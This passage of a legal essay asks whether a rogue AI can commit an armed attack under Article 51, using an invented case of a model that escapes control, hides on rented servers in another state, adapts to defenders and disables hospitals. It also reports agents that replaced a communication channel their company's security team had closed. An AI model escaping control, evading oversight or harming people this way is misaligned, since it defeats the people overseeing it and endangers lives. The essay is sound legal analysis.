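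Tsagourias's use of intention causes more trouble. A strike on an armed group may do serious damage to the country where the group is, and he has to explain why the strike is not an armed attack on that country. He answers partly that the defending state has no hostile intention, citing the Oil Platforms judgment. But if an armed attack requires hostile intention, it is not simply a factual occurrence, and software might be unable to commit one. He would do better to rely on the rule that there is no self-defence against lawful force, which does not depend on anyone's state of mind.

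The word "attack" may itself imply an agent. A dog can attack a child, but a flood attacks a village only figuratively. The French text of Article 51, which is equally authentic, uses "agression armée", which suggests an aggressor more strongly than the English does. Neither word clearly requires a human being, but both suggest something that acts on a target, rather than just a harmful event.

The word "armed" is a smaller problem. A rogue AI that took control of military drones and flew them into a city would be armed in the ordinary sense. If the AI only used malicious code against a power grid, the victim state would have to argue that code can be a weapon, as it would if another state had launched the same operation.

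### Floods, epidemics and a wrecked tanker

A purely factual definition of an armed attack would also include too much. A flood from an upstream country or an epidemic that spreads across a border can kill more people than most armed attacks, but nobody thinks Article 51 applies to either. The requirement that force be necessary would rule out its use in most such cases, because bombing would not stop an epidemic, but not in all of them. If a badly maintained dam were about to collapse, the country downstream might save many lives by destroying part of it early to let the water out slowly.

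A real case of this kind occurred in 1967, when the Torrey Canyon, a Liberian oil tanker, ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters. After other measures failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil before it reached the coast. It would have been strange to say that the oil had attacked Britain. The British government gave no formal legal justification, and the International Law Commission later used the incident as an example of necessity.

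The Charter also has a separate category for dangers without an author. In September 2014 the Security Council declared the Ebola outbreak in Africa a threat to international peace and security, but this declaration gave no state a right of self-defence. The drafters of Article 51 could have referred to threats or grave dangers, but they chose the narrower term "armed attack".

The older doctrine on which Tsagourias relies makes a similar distinction. He traces self-defence to a broad right of self-preservation that covered any danger to the state. But the Italian jurist Pasquale Fiore, in a passage Tsagourias quotes that was published in French in 1868, derives self-defence only from the right to repel external attacks and mentions the right to remove other harmful conditions separately. Even when states had much more freedom to use force, at least one leading writer did not think every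 danger justified self-defence.

Anyone who wants to extend Article 51 to a rogue AI must therefore explain why it belongs with armies and armed groups rather than with the Torrey Canyon's oil. Britain bombed a foreign ship on the open sea, but a rogue AI would probably be running on another state's territory. If Kreß is right, necessity cannot justify a use of force there, so the classification could determine whether a state may lawfully use force against the AI.

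### Possible limits on what counts as an attacker

A lawyer could limit the extension in several ways. The table shows which cases each limit would include and exclude.

| Condition for an armed attack | Would include | Would exclude | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human beings carried it out | Armies, armed groups, gangs using AI | Every rogue AI, floods, epidemics | Leaves the victim without a right of self-defence, however many people die |
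| A human-made object or system caused the harm | Rogue AI, drifting mines, collapsing dams | Natural floods and epidemics | Turns industrial accidents into armed attacks |
| The harm was aimed at a particular state | An AI that selects one country's hospitals | Floods, and malicious programs that spread at random | Excludes an AI that harms many countries without selecting any |
| The attacker could understand a demand to stop | States, organised groups, some AI systems | Floods, animals, simple malicious programs | Excludes an AI that nobody can reason with |
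| The attacker pursued a goal and adapted to resistance | Armies, armed groups, an AI that changes its methods when defenders respond | Floods, drifting mines, programs with fixed instructions | Includes some animals, and adaptation is a matter of degree |

A rule that requires a human attacker offers certainty and fits all existing practice. Its supporters must accept the gap in protection that Jennings criticised in 1986, and some will. The rule would also give a government that suspected a person was behind the attack an incentive to overstate how sure it was.

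Requiring that the harm come from something human-made would exclude floods, but it has little to do with the meaning of "attack". If a chemical plant leaks poison over a border, the source is human-made, yet the country downwind has suffered a disaster, not an armed attack. A requirement of aim is closer to the ordinary meaning and has some support in the Oil Platforms judgment. But it would protect states least against an AI that disabled hospitals everywhere to take their computing power. The ability to understand a demand matters for negotiation, and so for necessity, but it would be perverse if an attacker did not count as one because it could not understand demands.

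Goal-directed behaviour that adapts to resistance is the most promising of these conditions, because it helps explain why a victim might need force. Defenders can stop a malicious program with fixed instructions by repairing the flaw it uses. An adaptive system looks for another flaw, and may move to new machines when defenders shut down the old ones. OpenAI's agents did something similar on a small scale in July 2026, when they replaced a message channel that the company's security team had closed. Passive protection may fail against such a system, as it does against a determined armed group.

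Adaptive, goal-directed behaviour is still too broad a condition on its own. A tiger pursues a goal and learns to avoid hunters, and a virus population can evolve resistance to a drug, although no single virus pursues a goal. Requiring the attacker to be a human-made system as well as to show this behaviour would exclude tigers, natural epidemics and collapsing dams, but include a rogue AI that kept attacking a country's hospitals in new ways.

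Even this combination would exclude a crude program that destroyed every hospital network in a country within an hour, yet include a more sophisticated system that did less damage. The victim would also have to show, perhaps within hours, that the system was adapting by itself and that no person was giving it new instructions.

An opponent of the author-neutral reading could object that any such limit undermines the argument, because the reading's appeal is that nobody has to examine the attacker, and applying this test means examining it closely. The best reply is that the test concerns how the harm comes about, not the legal status of whoever causes it. Theft requires that somebody take something, and that requirement is the same for every thief. Similarly, a lawyer can say that an attack requires conduct directed at a target without saying that the attacker must be a state, a group or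 a human being.

That reply is reasonable as an interpretation of the word "attack". But its particular test has no basis in any treaty, judgment or state practice, and governments could just as easily choose a stricter one. Corten and Tladi would not need to discuss the test, because in their view a rogue AI would not count as an armed attacker, for the same reason that an armed group acting alone would not.

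## A worked case: a rogue AI running on servers in another state

Lawyers' disagreements about a rogue AI are easier to see when they all apply their views to the same facts. The case of State A and State B is invented, including all its numbers.

A person who is never identified downloads an open-weight AI model, modifies it and loses control of it. The system rents computing power under false names in two commercial data centres in State B and locks the hosting companies out of the accounts. It then begins to disable hospitals and parts of the electricity grid in State A. Whenever A's engineers repair one flaw, it finds another. In two days, 400 people in A die as a result, most of them patients.

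A traces the system to the two buildings and alerts B's government, which knew nothing about it. B could cut the power to both buildings immediately, but they also house its emergency-call network. B asks for 72 hours to move that network and then shut the buildings down. A's air force could destroy the buildings the same night, which would kill about 40 staff. The Security Council has not acted.

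The nearest published exercise is *Scenario 14*, one of a collection of hypothetical cases kept by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. In it, a non-state group in one country disables health care in another with ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. The first question in the analysis is whether a state is responsible for the group's campaign. In A's case that question is easy, because no state is responsible for the AI system, and the difficult questions come afterwards.

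### Whether the attack is grave enough

Many governments have published papers on how international law applies to cyber operations, and they largely agree on measuring an operation's gravity by comparing its scale and effects with those of a conventional attack. Austria's April 2024 paper, reproduced in CCDCOE's *National position of Austria (2024)* (2024), treats a cyber operation as an armed attack if it causes significant death or injury, or substantial material damage or destruction. New Zealand gives the example of an operation that disables a nuclear reactor's cooling system, causing serious damage and loss of life. Norway mentions one that crashes an aircraft. According to CCDCOE's *Self defence*, operations that kill or seriously injure a number of people would undoubtedly qualify.

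A can therefore rely on the 400 deaths. Its case would be weaker if it had only the blackout. Austria gives the example of a cyber operation that severely damages a power station and leaves much of a country without electricity for several hours. It calls this an unlawful use of force but does not say that it would be an armed attack. Singapore would count a sustained, long-term outage of critical infrastructure as an armed attack, while the Netherlands warns that there is no international consensus on operations that cause neither deaths nor physical damage.

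B's lawyers might raise the weak objection that the AI system only switched off computers, and that patients died later because ventilators stopped or ambulances arrived late. Norway does consider how directly consequences follow from an operation, but anyone can foresee that patients will die if a hospital loses its power and records.

A also has to add up many separate incidents, because the system disabled the hospitals one after another. Austria accepts that a series of cyber operations can together amount to an armed attack. France and Singapore agree, provided that the same attacker, or several attackers acting together, carried them out. That condition is hard to apply to software. *How to Count AIs*, an article on legal liability, points out that AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge, which makes it difficult to say which one caused a given harm. In A's case this probably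 does not matter, because the copies in the two buildings share their work, and even half of the 400 deaths would be enough for an armed attack.

### Who the attacker is

Even governments that agree about gravity have different views on who can commit an armed attack. Austria accepts that non-state actors can, on two conditions. The attack must cross a border, and the other state must either harbour or substantially support the attackers, or be unable to stop them because it has no authority at all over the territory. B did not know about the system and governs its whole territory, so on Austria's view A has not suffered an armed attack, regardless of how many people have died.

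Austria in effect makes the host government's conduct part of the definition of an armed attack. Supporters of the "unwilling or unable" test consider that conduct later, when they ask whether the victim may use force on the host's territory. A therefore has no right of self-defence under Austria's approach, while under the other it has a right that it may not yet be able to use in B.

France wrote in 2019 that an armed attack must be carried out, directly or indirectly, by a state. It made an exception for its own operations against Islamic State, which it said had the characteristics of a "quasi-State". An AI system on rented servers, with no territory or population, has none of those characteristics. The United States, Germany, Denmark, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom accept self-defence against non-state attackers in cyberspace. All of these governments evidently had hackers and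 armed groups in mind.

Brazil rejects self-defence against non-state actors, arguing that cyber operations are so hard to trace that it may be impossible to check whether a state is abusing the right. This concern is especially relevant to a rogue AI. If A announced that nobody controlled the system and then bombed the data centres in B, other governments could hardly verify the claim from the ruins.

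Haataja (2024), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, would deny that the system is an attacker. He argues that autonomous cyber software is a tool rather than a separate legal entity, because people set its ultimate goal even if it works out the steps itself. But he was examining software that states develop and use. In A's case, the person who modified the model did not choose A as a target and cannot call the system off, so it is hard to say that anybody is using it.

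In *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context*, O'Meara (2025) argues that a victim may not respond with force until it has identified the author of the attack, whether a state or a non-state actor. Applied strictly, this rule would leave A without a remedy, because the only human who might count as the author is unknown.

The reasons for the rule are easier to satisfy. O'Meara wants defensive force to hit only the attacker, and he warns that computers in one country may just be relaying an attack from another. State A could answer that concern by proving that the model itself runs in the two buildings. It would also need good evidence that no person is still giving the system instructions.

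Suppose that A can prove all this, and that a rogue AI can be an armed attacker, perhaps because it pursues a goal and adapts when defenders resist. A then has a right of self-defence in principle, but must still show that it may use that right in B.

### Whether the attack is still going on

The attack continues while hospitals keep failing. Roscini accepts an "almost irrebuttable presumption" that the victim of a continuing attack cannot protect itself without force. The presumption makes sense when the attacker is the state the victim wants to strike, since nobody should have to negotiate with an advancing army. It makes much less sense against B, which has attacked nobody and has offered to stop the system.

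Suppose instead that the system shows no activity on the third day. O'Meara notes that malicious code may do its damage long after it enters a network, so this does not prove that the attack is over. He also distinguishes between gaining the ability to attack later and being committed to an attack. If A's engineers search other hospitals and find dormant copies of the code that disabled the first ones, A can reasonably describe the inactivity as a pause in one campaign. If they find only that the system once had access to other networks, A has much less evidence that another attack is close.

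Australia would allow force before an attack begins if the attacker is "clearly committed" to it and the victim is about to lose its last chance of an effective defence. The African Union calls anticipatory self-defence controversial. Commitment would be hard to prove for a system whose aims nobody understands, although the 400 deaths are good evidence of what it may do again.

### The request for 72 hours

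If people keep dying at the same rate, about 600 more will die during the 72 hours. A government could not easily tell its citizens that international law required it to wait. But that estimate holds only if A can do nothing to protect its hospitals in the meantime, and the requirement of necessity means A must check whether it can.

A has some alternatives to force within its own territory, such as disconnecting hospitals from the internet, bringing in generators and returning to paper records. O'Meara writes that force is unnecessary if passive defences, such as repairing flaws and blocking intrusions, can stop an attack reliably and completely. They probably cannot do that against a system that keeps finding new flaws, but they might reduce deaths, which would give B more time.

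A could also send its own military hackers into the servers to shut the system down. This would infringe B's sovereignty, but it might not count as force in the legal sense and might kill nobody. If the hack had a good chance of working within hours, A could not lawfully bomb the buildings first. However, O'Meara warns that a program that copies itself into other people's computers usually fails the necessity test, because the defender cannot aim it at the attacker alone. A program that searched for the AI system across all of B's networks would have this fault.

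The alternative is to persuade B to cut the power at once. B would lose its emergency-call network for a time, but an air strike would also knock out that network, destroy the buildings and kill about 40 people. An immediate shutdown is therefore better for both countries than a strike. A should demand it and offer mobile communications equipment and technicians to keep B's emergency calls running.

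If B accepts, A has no need for force. If B insists on the full 72 hours despite a workable offer, it is putting its own population ahead of perhaps 600 people in A. Under the Bethlehem Principles, a state that rejects a reasonable and effective plan counts as unwilling, so supporters of the "unwilling or unable" test could accept a strike. B could reply that A had no right to decide how many people in B should go without ambulances. That reply would be strong if A's equipment was untested, but weak if B had refused to look at it.

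A strike on the first night, before A had made any such offer, would be unlawful even on a generous reading of Article 51. O'Meara writes that if the host state acts effectively, alone or with the victim, it is on the face of it not necessary for the victim to use force there. B's plan is slow, but A has no evidence yet that it will fail.

Whether force is necessary can also change from hour to hour. Roscini stresses that the necessity condition applies throughout a defensive operation, not only when a government decides to begin it. If B disconnected one building after 20 hours, A would lose any right to bomb it and would have to recall any aircraft already on their way that could still turn back.

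### The 40 staff

The main question under proportionality is whether A uses more force than it needs to stop the attack, rather than how the roughly 40 people the strike would kill compare with the perhaps 600 it would save. O'Meara adds that the operation as a whole must not do excessive harm to civilians or to other states' interests, and he considers civilian harm the clearest sign of disproportionate force. In B, that harm would include the 40 deaths and any harm to people who could not call an ambulance.

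The 40 staff have no part in the attack. Some may be the engineers trying to disconnect the system, so the strike could kill the people most likely to end the attack without force. A would have to explain why it could not warn them first. Webster demanded a similar explanation from Britain over the people aboard the Caroline. A data centre, unlike an armed group, cannot move after a warning. A would have good reason not to warn the staff only if it had evidence that the system might detect the warning and copy itself elsewhere before the aircraft arrived.

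A would also have to comply with the law of armed conflict, which governs how states fight regardless of whether they have a right to use force. That law forbids attacks on civilians and civilian buildings. Roscini notes that the law of self-defence might, in exceptional cases, allow a state to target a civilian object if that was essential to stopping an attack, but the law of armed conflict would still forbid it. A would therefore have to show that the rogue AI's use of the data centres had turned them into military objectives. That argument is familiar when an army moves into a factory, but it is much less certain when software that belongs to no army runs in a data centre.

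### The letter to the Security Council

If A uses force, it must report this to the Security Council immediately. Austria's paper applies the duty to defensive cyber measures too, so A would also have to report a forcible cyber operation against the servers. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice regarded a failure to report as possible evidence that a state did not itself believe it was acting in self-defence.

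Besides including the usual sentence about Article 51 in its letter, A should give the evidence that the model was running in the two buildings and that no person was directing it. A should also explain what it had asked B to do, how B had answered, and why A could not wait. Other governments' replies would probably be the first real state practice on whether a rogue AI can be an armed attacker. If those governments welcomed the strike but didn't address its legal basis, lawyers would face the same uncertainty as they did after October 2001.

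Action by the Council could suspend A's right to use force. Roscini argues that this depends on whether the Council's measures are effective, not on their type. A resolution that only condemned the attack and called for cooperation would leave the right intact. If the Council ordered B to shut down both buildings within six hours and B obeyed, A would no longer need to use force or have the right to do so.

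### If B consents, fails or refuses

If B consents to a strike, A does not need Article 51 to justify entering B's territory. But B may limit its consent. It might admit A's engineers but not A's aircraft, and A would then violate B's sovereignty if it bombed the buildings anyway. The 40 staff also keep their own legal protection even if B consents. A government that agreed to a strike would almost certainly evacuate the buildings first, so the strike might kill no one.

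B may also try to stop the system and fail. Suppose that after 72 hours B has moved its emergency network and shut down one building, but the system has taken control of the doors and backup generators in the other. By then about 1,000 people may have died in A. B has probably broken no rule. According to Austria's paper, a state must take reasonable measures to prevent harm from its territory, but it does not have to succeed or monitor every computer in the country.

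The United States told a UN expert group in 2014 that a victim of a cyber attack must make a reasonable, good-faith effort to obtain the territorial state's consent, and may then act without it if that state is unwilling or unable to stop the attack. On this view, A could strike the second building. Austria would disagree, because B still has authority over its territory and so is not "unable" as Austria uses the word.

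If B refuses to act at all, its legal position is much worse. It now knows about the system, so it has a duty to take all reasonable measures. In one of Austria's examples, a government learns of a criminal hacking group on its territory and refuses to investigate. Austria concludes that this government has violated its duty of due diligence. The hackers in that example only encrypt a foreign ministry's files, and Austria does not discuss self-defence there.

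A would argue that B was now harbouring the system, which would satisfy Austria's second condition. This argument has some merit, because B would be knowingly leaving the machines on while people died. But "harbouring" normally means giving somebody shelter, and B could say it was only refusing a foreign government's order to switch off its own emergency calls. France's 2019 paper would support B, since it rejects the idea that a state's failure to stop attacks from its territory creates an exception to the ban on force.

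### Copies in State C

Suppose copies of the system are also running in State C and could keep up the attack at full strength without the machines in B. A strike in B would then kill about 40 people without saving anyone. Force that cannot help stop an attack is not necessary, whoever the attacker is, so A would have no right to bomb the data centres.

The answer is less clear if the strike would weaken the attack without ending it. If the copies in C could disable only half as many hospitals without the machines in B, destroying those machines might save many lives. Self-defence does not require a single operation to end the whole attack. An air force may bomb one airfield, for example, even though the enemy has others. But A would have to show that the reduction was likely to last. The benefit would soon disappear if the system could rent replacement machines in another country within an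 hour.

B's refusal to act would not give A a right to use force in C either. C might know nothing about the copies on its territory, and A would have to ask it for help and wait for an answer. O'Meara quotes a warning that investigators may trace one cyber attack back to more than a hundred states. A could not realistically make a separate case for force against each of so many states while the attack continued. It would do better to organise a simultaneous shutdown, because switching off the machines in one country at a time might let the system move.

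The table shows how the four main readings apply to the case, assuming that A has met the conditions of necessity and proportionality except where noted.

| Question | State-only reading | Harbouring argument | "Unwilling or unable" test | Author-neutral reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are 400 deaths grave enough? | Yes, but only an attack by a state counts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who is the attacker? | Nobody, because no state is behind the system | B, if it knowingly shelters the system | The test presupposes an attacker and does not identify one | The AI system, if an attack needs no human author |
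| What must A show about B? | That the attack is B's own act | That B knew of the system and let it stay | That B will not or cannot stop the system | That A needs to use force in B, with a reason why B must tolerate it |
| B asks for 72 hours | No force | No force | No force while B's plan is reasonable | No force while B's plan or another alternative may work in time |
| B consents to a strike | Force by consent | Force by consent | Force by consent | Force by consent |
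| B tries and fails | No force | No force | Force against the servers | Force against the servers, if B must tolerate it |
| B refuses to act | No force, unless B directs the system or adopts its attacks | Force, possibly against B itself | Force against the servers | Force against the servers, if B must tolerate it |
| Copies also run in C | No force in B or C | Force in C only if C also shelters the system | A must apply the test to C separately | Force in B only if it would weaken the attack, and a separate justification for C |

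The author-neutral reading lets A treat the AI as an armed attacker, but does not by itself justify using force in B's territory. The "unwilling or unable" test addresses when A may use force there, but assumes there is an armed attacker. A would need both arguments to justify a strike without B's consent, and each is disputed even when the attackers are human.

### When every state is "unable"

Terranova wrote about armed groups that use AI, mainly in physical attacks such as drone swarms, not about an AI system acting alone. She expects AI weapons to spread faster than defences against them, because effective defences take a lot of money and labour. Some states, perhaps all, may then count as "unable" to stop the attackers, and the test does not require the intervening state to be any better at stopping them than the state it enters.

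The problem is worse with a rogue AI that can copy itself. If "unable" means unable to contain the system, every country may be unable, including A, which cannot keep it out of its own hospitals. Any state where a copy appeared would then meet the test. A powerful victim state could choose where to strike, and would probably choose the countries least able to object.

A narrower meaning of "unable" would avoid this result. B might count as able if it can shut down the machines on its own territory, even if copies survive elsewhere. Almost any government that controls its territory can do this, if necessary by demolishing a building. Even in the case where B tries and fails, its army could evacuate the second data centre and destroy it. A government that declined to do so would be unwilling to accept the damage rather than unable to act. Under this meaning, governments would mostly be unable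 only in places where they have lost control, which is close to Austria's position.

If states dropped the word "unable", as Terranova proposes, the victim could act without consent only if the territorial state refused both to deal with the threat itself and to accept help that was reasonably likely to work. A poor government would then not put its sovereignty at risk if it accepted such help. Terranova would prefer the same rule for all attacks, because a special rule for AI would make an unclear doctrine more confusing.

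Her proposal works well at first in this case. A would have to offer technicians and equipment before it considered a strike, and B could accept them without admitting foreign aircraft. But she also allows the victim to go further without approval if it finds, after working with the territorial state, that the permitted help is insufficient. If A's and B's engineers fail together and A concludes that only bombing will work, A may act even if B still objects. A would then be relying on B's inability again, and would again be the judge of it. The proposal would still be worth adopting because it requires the victim to try cooperation first, and in the invented case cooperation would probably save the 40 staff.

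If states kept the word "unable", Terranova would ask the victim, A, to show in its Article 51 letter that it was better able to deal with the threat, by comparing the two states' resources and their responses to earlier attacks. This would work badly against a rogue AI if A could count bombs as ability, since A has a stronger air force than many countries that might host a copy. The comparison should be about which state can stop the system with the least harm. That would usually be B, whose staff have the keys to the buildings.

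### What remains if the AI is not an attacker

If a rogue AI cannot commit an armed attack, A may still use force in B with B's consent or the Security Council's authorisation. Without either, A is limited to measures short of force. It can defend its own networks and put diplomatic and economic pressure on B. If B breaches its duty to act, A can also take countermeasures, though Austria's paper confirms that these must not involve force. Finally, A could plead necessity, which can excuse an otherwise unlawful act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. *European Approaches to the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (Schmitt and Vihul, 2024) lists necessity among the prominent topics in the positions that 13 of the 27 EU members had published by April 2024. Kreß and others deny that necessity can excuse force that Article 2(4) forbids,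 so it would be a poor defence for bombing the data centres. It might cover a cyber operation that switched off the servers without damaging them, but B could still object that cutting off its emergency calls had seriously harmed one of its own essential interests.
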